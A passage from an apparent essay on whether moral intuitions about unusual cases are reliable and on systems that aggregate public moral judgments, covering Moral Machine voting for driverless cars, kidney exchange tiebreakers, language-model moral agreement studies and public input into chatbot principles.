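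4. So verdicts on thought experiments deserve less trust than verdicts on everyday cases.

The footbridge case fits the first two premises well, since it is rare and makes violence save lives.

The third premise is the weakest. Alexander's argument gives it some support, because a person who has only seen violence do harm may never have learned whether it is the violence or the harm that matters. But people also get a lot of practice with cases that separate features which usually occur together. Someone deciding whether to tell a grieving friend a comforting lie has to choose between kindness and honesty, and many people make such choices every week.

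Order effects don't give the premise much support either, since they aren't limited to strange cases. The 2012 study also found them in cases of moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm, as when two people drive home drunk and only one hits a pedestrian. Such cases are familiar, but they do separate bad conduct from bad results, so the order effects fit the part of the premise about separated features better than the part about unusualness. To support the whole premise, a study would have to show that order matters more in strange cases than in equally difficult familiar ones.

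Separating features that usually occur together can also make people disagree without any error, as with Ana and Ben, whose values never change. Machery needs the further claim that people become worse at applying their values, or that at least one set of values is mistaken.

### Greene's argument from lack of experience

Greene's argument concerns how people reach their verdicts. It can be reconstructed as follows:

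1. Fast moral reactions are reliable only when evolution, culture or personal life has provided enough experience with a problem.
2. Some moral problems, including many that philosophers invent, lie outside that experience.
3. People rely largely on fast reactions to judge those problems.
4. So their verdicts on those problems deserve less trust.

Intuitive physics shows why someone might accept the first premise. Many people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it travels straight. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* calls a characteristic error of this kind a signature limit, and notes that in other areas of thinking such limits persist even in experts. They arise because fast processes have to take shortcuts.

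The second premise is harder to defend, because it depends on what counts as enough experience. If we decide that people lack experience with the footbridge case because we think they judge it badly, the argument is circular.

The usual reply is that the footbridge case has an odd setting but familiar parts. According to the lecture notes, a full defense of this reply would have to identify every important part and show that the parts and their combination are familiar. Nobody seems to have done this. But the reply can weaken Greene's argument without a full defense, since he also has to explain which experience is missing.

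The notes also raise a problem for anyone who trusts everyday cases and doubts only strange ones. If fast moral reactions have signature limits, some ordinary-looking cases may exceed them, even for people with plenty of experience. A case could then be common and still be unfamiliar in Greene's sense.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results cast some doubt on the third premise. If people distinguished between the trolley cases only because of a quick emotional reaction, reflection should have made them treat the cases more alike. Instead, people in the reflection group were less likely to rate their two cases equally (39%, compared with 54% of the others). This result isn't decisive, because people may have spent the extra time looking for reasons to support their first reaction.

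Greene's argument also assumes that moral judgments are like judgments about the physical world, which can get the facts wrong. They might instead be like judgments about grammar. A sentence is grammatical largely because competent speakers accept it, so they can't all be mistaken about their own language. If morality worked like that, fast reactions couldn't be wrong across a whole range of cases. Even then, according to the notes, philosophers shouldn't rely on their own verdicts, because linguists have found that experts' judgments are a poor substitute for careful experiments.

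### Do clear cases resist order effects?

Another defense of thought experiments is that the order in which cases are presented affects people's judgments only about cases they are unsure of. On this view, philosophers can keep using the clear cases and discard the rest.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested one version of this idea, citing a 2010 paper by Wright. Of the philosophers, 40% said they had a stable opinion about trolley problems and double effect before the experiment. The order of the cases affected them no less than it affected the others. People's sense that their view is settled is therefore a poor guide to whether their verdict will change.

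The difference between the cases gives the defense more support. Most people rated pushing the hiker as clearly bad, and the order of the cases barely changed that rating. Ratings of the switch case averaged close to the neutral midpoint, and order moved them by a full point. But a clear case isn't necessarily an ordinary one, since pushing a hiker in front of a boxcar is about as strange as throwing a switch. If verdicts are stable because the cases are clear, strangeness alone is no reason to distrust a verdict.

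Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher famous for her work on the trolley problem, would change her mind because someone reversed the order of two cases. But they say they have yet to find evidence of a level of expertise that protects people from the influence of order.

### Whether intuitions differ between groups

Experimental philosophers have also asked whether verdicts depend on who is judging. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* cites Machery's book for the view that demographic differences in verdicts would have dramatic implications for how philosophers work. If a verdict depends on where someone grew up, a philosopher who treats it as evidence needs to explain why people who grew up elsewhere are wrong.

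In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) argues that such differences are much smaller than he and others had expected. One set of data covered 14 thought experiments, including the trolley problem, where researchers had suspected a gender difference. Men and women differed on only one of them, which wasn't a moral case.

Temporary surroundings also seem to matter little. Early studies suggested that disgusting smells and tastes made people's moral judgments harsher. Knobe cites an analysis of 51 such studies by Landy and Goodwin, who found a small effect that disappeared once they allowed for journals' preference for positive results.

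Judgments can be stable in Knobe's sense even when people disagree a great deal. In a large international study, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and said whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no. Knobe found no significant difference between world regions, but two people from the same region would still disagree about half the time.

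The same is true of the Plank of Carneades, a moral case in which a shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing another off a floating plank. People's ratings of how much he was to blame varied widely, but they varied by nearly the same amount among men as among women.

Knobe makes an exception for personality and thinking style. For example, more reflective people tend to be more willing to accept sacrificing someone in trolley problems, and people with more empathic concern are more strongly drawn to rules against harm. Such traits could help explain why people within every country disagree even when the countries' average judgments are similar.

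In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) reject the view that philosophical intuitions are stable across demographic groups. They accuse Knobe of cherry-picking the 30 studies he cited in a 2019 paper, and they list 100 studies that report differences, many of them about moral cases. They also point out that the well-known failures to replicate such differences all concern studies from two papers, which attracted replication attempts because they had provoked philosophers. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies supporting Knobe's view.

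Stich and Machery's list shows that group differences exist, but they don't report how large the differences are, and they admit that some are small. They count personality and thinking style as demographic, although Knobe treats those separately. The title of one paper on the list describes moral judgments as *robust* across gender, education, politics and religion. The total of over 40 million participants is also misleading, as they acknowledge, because nearly all of it comes from the Moral Machine and counts decisions, not people.

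Their more troubling point is that philosophers' own judgments may be unusual. They cite studies by Starmans and Friedman in which philosophers' judgments about whether someone in a story knew something were very different from those of both other academics and the public. Philosophers might therefore agree about a thought experiment because they have read the same books, or because people who see it differently leave the field. Starmans and Friedman suggest that training may create an "echo chamber of intuitions". Those studies were about knowledge, but if the same happens in ethics, agreement among philosophers would be weak evidence that they are right.

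Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that a study can show both a real difference and a striking similarity. One of his examples concerns a man whose personality changes after a brain injury. People in the United States and elsewhere are more likely to say that he is no longer the same person if he has become morally worse than if he has become better. Researchers found this pattern in all six cultures they studied, though in the Netherlands it was too weak to be statistically significant. The trolley results from 42 countries are similar, in that the order of support for the cases was the same everywhere but the level of support differed.

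Both sides can therefore be right about the data.

### Disagreement and error are different

In these debates, the claim that people disagree more about unusual cases is easy to confuse with the claim that their verdicts on those cases are less reliable (less likely to be correct), but neither claim implies the other.

More disagreement doesn't have to mean fewer correct verdicts. Suppose each moral question has one right answer, and that in some society 90% of people approve of slavery and 60% would divert the trolley. Only 10% are right about slavery, which is an ordinary matter to them, but at least 40% are right about the trolley, whichever answer is correct. If moral questions instead have no answer beyond each person's own values, two people can disagree about every exotic case without either making a mistake.

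Verdicts can also be unreliable when everyone agrees. Suppose everyone chose the certain program in a survey that counted lives saved, and everyone chose the gamble in a survey that counted deaths. If the two descriptions are equivalent and one program is better, everyone would be wrong in one of the surveys.

The trolley cases show a milder version of this. Philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey agreed more about diverting the trolley than about pushing someone off the footbridge, but the order in which the cases were presented had a larger effect on verdicts about diverting it.

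Holding the same verdicts over time isn't enough to show that they're reliable either. In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe describes three of his intuitions about moral luck: a careless person who does no harm deserves little blame, one who does harm deserves a lot, and the difference in outcome can't affect how much blame they deserve. He holds all three steadily, but they can't all be true.

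The two claims therefore need different tests. Comparing disagreement rates, even for well-matched cases, can't show whether verdicts are reliable. Testing reliability requires either a known right answer, which is rarely available in ethics, or evidence that people contradict themselves. Contradictions can only set an upper limit on how many people are right, because someone who answers consistently could still be wrong each time. In the disease problem, if one program is better, at most 56% of the philosophers chose it, averaged over the two wordings.

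## Systems built from people's votes: driverless cars and kidney exchange

Machines may have to act in cases that people have never judged. Some researchers propose that a machine should then decide as the population would have. They ask people to judge a sample of cases, fit a model to each person's answers, combine the models, and apply the result to new cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this "virtual democracy". How the models are combined hardly matters when people agree about the new case, but it can determine the outcome when they disagree.

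### Four steps from clicks to decisions

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for driverless cars that can't avoid a crash. It has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website, or about 14 each.
2. **Model each voter.** They described each outcome with 23 numbers, including counts of 20 types of character and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each voter has a weight for every number, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum. The model assumes that voters usually, but not always, choose the outcome with the higher score.
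3. **Combine the voters.** They averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. This happens in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult every model.
4. **Decide.** The car scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the highest. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle the matter.

The formula can score any combination of characters, including ones nobody has seen. But it assumes that voters keep the same weights in every case and that the features simply add up. It therefore treats killing ten men as exactly ten times as bad as killing one, although the website never showed more than five characters in a group. The formula can't represent a voter who holds jaywalking against adults but not against children. It also leaves out injuries and uncertain outcomes, a limitation Noothigattu and colleagues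 acknowledge.

### What 98% accuracy means

Noothigattu and colleagues report that the averaged weights picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when the car had two options and 95.1% of the time when it had ten. They call this accuracy, but it doesn't measure how well the system predicts people's choices. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together, so the researchers couldn't check the models against that.

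They did test the modeling step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner from five options 84.3% of the time. Raising the number of comparisons to 100 per voter increased this to 92.4%. With 30 comparisons per voter, doubling the number of features lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 74.6%, while doubling the number of voters instead raised it to 89.3%.

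The Moral Machine data have more features than any of these simulations and fewer comparisons per person. Each person's 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. *Proportional Aggregation* treats such individual models as too inaccurate and fits one model per country instead. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters, which is reasonable if the errors are random.

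### One hundred voters, two rules

Suppose 60 voters have Ana's weights from earlier (1 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B) and 40 have Ben's (0.5 for A and 1 for B). They vote on two proposals, and each voter says yes to a proposal if its score under their own weights is positive.

| | First proposal: A = 1, B = 0.8 | Second proposal: A = 1, B = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 1.4 (yes) | 0.25 (yes) |
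| Each of the 40 | 1.3 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| Majority vote | Yes, 100 to 0 | Yes, 60 to 40 |
| Averaged weights (0.8 and 0.7) | 1.36 (yes) | −0.25 (no) |

Majority voting and averaging give the same result for the first proposal but different results for the second. A majority vote counts only which side each person is on, so the 60 win. Averaging also counts how far each score is from zero, so the 40 win because their scores are four times as far from zero as those of the 60.

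That is fair only if people's scores are comparable. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, large weights mean a voter answers consistently, not necessarily that they care more. If the 40 had answered less consistently, so that their fitted weights were a third as large, the averaged weights would have favored the second proposal.

The two rules conflict more often as the correlation between features A and B falls. If A and B vary as in the earlier model of Ana and Ben, the rules rank two options differently about 1% of the time when the correlation is 0.95, 8% when it is 0 and 19% when it is −0.8. A developer who compared the rules only on cases where the features are strongly correlated would conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

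The 98.2% figure wouldn't reveal this conflict either, because the vote among the models treats each person's answer as a probability. For the second proposal, the model gives each of the 60 a 60% chance of saying yes and each of the 40 a 16% chance. The expected yes vote is 42%, so this test would also produce a no. That forecast is right if people's answers to close calls vary that much, but if everyone simply votes the way they lean, the proposal would win 60 to 40.

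Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the voters are combined into one model, all the common voting rules select the option with the highest averaged score. They conclude that the choice of voting rule no longer matters, but averaging the voters' weights was itself a choice of rule. Averaging does avoid the cycles that majority voting can produce, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

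### Pooled models and vetoes

Developers often skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everyone's pooled choices. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the standard ways of doing this can rank one option below another even when every voter prefers the first. The fit minimizes the total error over all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous one wrong if that reduces the error on the rest. Averaging the voters' true weights avoids this, because if every voter's weights score one option higher than another, the average weights do too.

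Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimous and majority preferences, but they assume that a weighted sum can reproduce each voter's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and add a correction to each option's score. Majority preferences can form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and their method breaks each circle by dropping some of these preferences. The corrected scores respect all the remaining majority preferences and every unanimous one.

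However, a new option has no correction, so only the weights apply to it and the guarantee no longer holds. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also look for weights that make fewer mistakes without the correction. On one real dataset, these weights went against unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than the standard fit did. *Accounting for Context* (2026) finds that a broad class of methods for combining moral preferences can also override a preference everyone shares, and attributes this to the methods' insensitivity to context.

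Another approach is to rule out unacceptable options before choosing a winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study several ways to do this in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). One requires a minimum share of approval, so the second proposal above would pass if the minimum were half and fail if it were two-thirds. Another gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group of 40% of voters could block an option if all its members disapproved of it and agreed that more than 60% of the available options were better.

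### Public judgments as a tiebreaker for kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets may tie, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to choose among them.

The kidney exchange researchers first asked 100 people which patient attributes should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behavior and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

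Freedman and colleagues converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers patient i to patient j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). These are four of the eight scores:

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 1 |
| Young, light drinker, skin cancer | 0.236 |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 |
| Old, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 0.003 |

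The scores imply that people almost always prefer the first patient to the last. But only about 70% would prefer the light drinker with cancer to the healthy heavy drinker, a disagreement rate of 42%. That comparison requires weighing general health against drinking habits.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one weight per attribute, which a system would need in order to score patients unlike those in the survey. This model appears to rank the eight patients in the same order, although their table shows a different one. The effects of attributes such as being old and drinking heavily should multiply in this model, and the scores in the table fit that pattern only if some are listed beside the wrong patients.

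The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score, so it never reduces the number of transplants to help a favored patient. The researchers thought it inappropriate to allow that because they hadn't asked anyone to weigh, say, two patients of one kind against three of another.

In simulations, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients overall, as the standard one did. But it matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. This mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types.

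Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, made little difference overall, but it could change the outcome of an individual case. Suppose the algorithm must choose either the first and last patients in the table or two young light drinkers with skin cancer. The original scores favor the first pair by 1.003 to 0.473, while the evenly spaced weights favor the second by 1.998 to 1.993. Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

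### The same question, ten times

In most such systems, people answer each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, in changing positions to make them harder to recognize.

In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were controversial. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. Their unusual answers took longer on average, so haste probably wasn't the cause. People also changed their answers more often when their other answers suggested they gave the two patients similar priority.

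In a single survey, such wavering looks like disagreement between people. The repeated answers allow a rough estimate of how much it adds for the three controversial pairs:

| Share of answers for the more popular patient | One person differs from their own earlier answer | Two people differ in a single survey | Two people differ if each gives their usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 19% | 50% | 50% |
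| 63% | 20% | 47% | 43% |
| 72% | 17% | 40% | 33% |

The last column assumes that supporters of both patients waver equally. Wavering added about seven points to the disagreement rate in the bottom row, where a clear majority favored one patient, and almost nothing in the top row, where people were already evenly split. In all three cases, most of the disagreement was between people whose usual answers differed.

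Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model of the same person was fitted to only one session and was therefore less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Even when a fixed rule generated the answers, models fitted to different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

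### Arguments for and against

Someone has to set priorities whether or not the public is consulted. Freedman and colleagues say committees often set the weights in kidney exchanges in an opaque and ad hoc way. A voting system makes the value judgments explicit, and simulations can show who would gain or lose before anyone uses it. It also doesn't require people to agree on an ethical theory first. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the argument that combining many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes.

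They also describe a more promising use of the method, at a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the problem well, and the cases were ordinary for them.

Averaging people's votes cancels out their mistakes only if they make different ones. If Moral Machine users spared higher-status characters because of an implicit bias, as Awad and colleagues suggested, averaging preserves that bias. Developers can leave out attributes that people reject as grounds for a decision. Freedman and colleagues did this with race, but they warn that subtler biases may remain.

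A system that always picks the highest score can also turn a slight preference into a strict rule. Visitors to the website spared women about 56% of the time. If that gives women a slightly higher average weight than men, a car choosing between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike will always spare the woman. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment in such a case. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that language models, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision about kidney allocation, even when they could choose a coin flip.

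Critics also question whether people's recorded preferences should decide what a car does. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine researchers, described the experiment as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his colleagues helped propose the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues openly say that they reused the data. That doesn't answer the objection, because people who clicked through 13 crashes out of curiosity might have answered differently if they had known a car would act on their choices.

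### Later answers and new kinds of case

A system trained on old answers may also become less accurate as people change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable. In three out of four tests, models trained on one session became significantly worse at predicting the least stable group's later answers.

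Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow people's earlier or later answers. Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, but their choices alone can't show which.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses Boerstler and colleagues' data to model how each person processes patients' attributes before choosing between them. Its models are at least as accurate as the standard ones. But both this paper and Keswani and colleagues' study predict choices between patients described by the same attributes as in training. Dong and colleagues use five datasets, including one on moral decisions, to check whether aggregation rules violate the principles behind them, but they don't ask people whether they accept the results.

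Freedman and colleagues recognize that a machine that learns from examples has to extrapolate safely to new environments. A direct test would fit models to people's choices in ordinary kidney cases, then ask the same people about a much stranger case. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, a transplant added at most 25 years of life, but researchers could ask about one that would add 500. A weighted sum would count 500 extra years as 20 times as good as 25, which would probably outweigh everything else about the patients, but many people might not agree.

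The test should also repeat its questions, because nobody can perfectly predict the answers of people who sometimes change their answer to the same question. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have been wrong about 13% of the time on Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs. If people were equally inconsistent on the stranger cases, only a higher error rate would show that the formula had failed to extrapolate.

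## Language models and public judgment in new situations

The systems for kidneys and driverless cars give each feature of a case an explicit weight, but chatbots have no explicit list of features and weights. They run on language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to produce responses people approve of. In the usual method, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its responses highly.

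Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a response that excuses a broken promise, and 30 prefer one that condemns it. The excusing response scores higher, so training pushes the chatbot to give it almost every time, and the view of the other 30 hardly appears in its answers.

### Split opinions, uniform answers

Russo and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing ten language models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Models may have memorized forum posts, so the researchers rewrote each post and kept only those that a model no longer recognized. They posed each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, about 32 on average, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the share among people.

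The best single models were off from the human split by 25 percentage points on average, and a pool of all the models by 22. They came close when nearly everyone agreed. When people split almost evenly, the pool was off by about 30 points and OpenAI's GPT models by 34.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by the size of the minority, which is 5 points for a 95–5 split and 45 points for a 55–45 split. The larger error on divisive dilemmas therefore shows that models' answers vary too little, not that models judge these dilemmas badly. If people split evenly and a model is off by 34 points, it gives one verdict 84% of the time. Two of its answers would differ 27% of the time, compared with 50% for two people.

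Most users ask a question only once, so they could easily mistake one side of an even split for the general view. The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Out of 60 moral values, the ten that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

These dilemmas are ordinary, so a case doesn't have to be exotic for a model to hide disagreement about it.

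### A gap on the clearest cases

A study of relationship advice seems to show the reverse. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from another Reddit forum. One measure, the leave ratio, rates from 0 to 1 how far the wording favors leaving a partner over staying. Van Nuenen also picked out 153 posts, many involving abuse or infidelity, on which at least 70% of the comments used language that favored leaving.

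| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top forum comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The gap between people and each model is wider in the last column, where people agreed most. The models' ratios also rose in these clear cases, by 40% to 70%, compared with 50% for the commenters. But the models started from a much lower level, so a similar proportional rise widened the absolute gap.

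The two studies also measured different things. Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict on someone's conduct, while van Nuenen measured willingness to recommend a drastic step. In one of van Nuenen's cases, a woman's husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to plan her exit, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and couples counseling. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they often described the problem the same way but gave different advice.

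The models' greater caution may be reasonable, because a reader hears only one partner's story and upvotes reward blunt advice. Van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum as correct. The caution also seems to be partly a default, since the models closed 38% of the gap with the forum in recommending that people leave when they were asked to reply as a forum commenter would.

The 153 posts offer a little evidence about familiarity. Controlling behavior was the topic of 28% of them but only 8% of all posts, and van Nuenen suggests that the forum agrees most on the stories its regulars know best. However, the selection counted only agreement on leaving, so a post wouldn't qualify if everyone thought the couple should talk things through.

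### The same verdict for different reasons

Stronger models match people's verdicts well on short, simple cases. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from a standard set of moral questions. Three people judged each item and chose reasons from a list for most types of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

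People and models differed more in their reasons. In one item, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the items about duties and excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant" (38%), while the three strongest models' was "morally wrong" (57%). People also cited promise-keeping much more often than the models.

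This could matter if the toll case changes slightly. Suppose the driver replies, "No, because this stolen car has an electronic pass." A judge who asks whether the excuse bears on the duty to pay cash will accept it, while a judge who reacts to the theft will reject it. Both would reject the excuse in the original item, just as Mr. Red and Ms. Green agree about the happiness of a millionaire and a prisoner.

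In the model of Ana and Ben, the two agree on 88% of choices when the correlation between their two moral features is 0.5, about as often as the strongest language models matched people. When the correlation is −0.8, they agree on only half, though neither person's values have changed. A high score on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of how often two judges will agree when the features are no longer positively correlated.

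Machidon and colleagues warn that models may generalize differently from people in new cases, but they didn't test this. Their evidence is also limited because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and because people disagreed with one another about reasons. For everyday wrongs, the principles two people chose overlapped by 42% on average, and a person's overlapped with a model's by 35%. The three strongest models overlapped with each other by 69%, so their difference from people looks systematic rather than random.

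Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual training on good behavior. Two models with identical behavioral training could then generalize to different values, depending on which principles their documents described, so the method can deliberately produce a pair like Mr. Red and Ms. Green.

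Combining several models doesn't necessarily help. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools models' judgments of forum dilemmas and adjusts the outlying models to fit the consensus. This makes the models more consistent, but it can also remove disagreement between models on questions that divide people.

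### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people directly how a chatbot should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had at least heard of generative AI, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed principles and added their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers, several of them from the AI company Anthropic, used the most widely accepted statements to train a model.

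Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, one side led by 75 points. If nobody had passed, that would be a split of 87.5% to 12.5% and a disagreement rate of 22%.

The researchers selected statements by their support in each of two groups, not just by total votes. Software sorted participants into the groups by similarity in voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other, and the cutoff was about 0.72. For example, if one group contains 80% of the participants, a statement with 98% support in that group and 60% in the smaller one has 90% support overall, but scores only 0.59 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

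About half of the concepts in the resulting list also appeared in the principles Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the list used. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and performed equally well on language and math. It was also more likely to give the scientific answer to questions such as whether the moon landing was faked.

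On political survey questions, however, the public version's answers were slightly less similar to those of every ideological group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who disagree about politics can still agree that a chatbot should be impartial, so staying impartial is one way for a model to handle their disagreement.

The method is less useful when a system must act. Many of the principles are general, such as being friendly or respectful, and people can accept them all while disagreeing about what they require. The selection also removes the most divisive statements, so the model gets the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most.

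### OpenAI's survey and the people behind the average

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific responses. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

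OpenAI looked for changes with support across the whole group. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences among the areas where OpenAI did not adopt proposed changes. OpenAI made the final decisions, and said its internal review also considered risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as mass political manipulation. Participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI couldn't be sure it had understood their views correctly.

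A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated and wrote criteria for a good reply to each of 986 prompts. The criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers published the full set and a short version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

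They then used the criteria to predict how people would rank new replies. The predictions matched the group's average order on about 75% of pairs, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. Even a perfect prediction of the group's order would often be wrong about individuals, because if 60% of people prefer one reply, predicting that reply for everyone is wrong for the other 40%.

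Neither project asked about exotic cases. Universal basic income and hiring discrimination are contested, but people have heard the arguments. With less familiar questions, a developer would also have to worry that participants were forming their views during the survey.

### What to do when people disagree

Suppose an AI system that manages a company's storage must decide whether to delete the uploaded mind of a man who died decades ago. Nobody has run the upload for years. Of 100 people, 55 would delete it and 45 would keep it.

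**Following the majority** means deleting the upload. This rule is simple and gives everyone an equal vote, but a question like this may have no stable majority. In Bigman and Gray's study, adding an equal-treatment option overturned an almost unanimous preference for saving children. If the survey about the upload had offered a third answer, such as moving it to cheaper storage, few people might have chosen deletion, in which case the person who wrote the question would have had more influence on the result than the voters.

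**Representing the spread of opinion** suits a chatbot that gives advice. Russo and colleagues did this by prompting models with different sets of values, drawn in proportion to how often people mention them on each topic, which improved the models' match with people by 64%. A chatbot could also tell the user that people are divided and explain why. But the storage system must either delete a file or keep it. If it deleted such minds at random 55% of the time, to match the share of people who favor deletion, it could delete one upload and keep an identical one for no reason that anyone accepts. It would also agree with a randomly chosen person only 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if it always deleted.

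**Choosing what no group finds terrible** might lead the system to move the upload to an archive. This protects minorities much as Huang and colleagues' scoring did, but the result depends on the choice of groups. Under their formula, a proposal with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81 and passes. If software divided the same people into four groups, each with 90% support, it would score 0.66 and fail. There may also be no acceptable compromise. If the archive were full, the system would have to delete this mind or another one.

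**Deferring to people** keeps humans in control and lets them correct the system if it misunderstands the situation. But someone has to decide which people it asks. The company's managers have the authority to answer, but they also pay for the storage. The uploaded man has the most to lose and can't reply unless someone runs him. A system that follows its user can therefore impose one side of a moral dispute on people who weren't consulted. Deferring is also impossible when there is no time to ask, as in a car crash.

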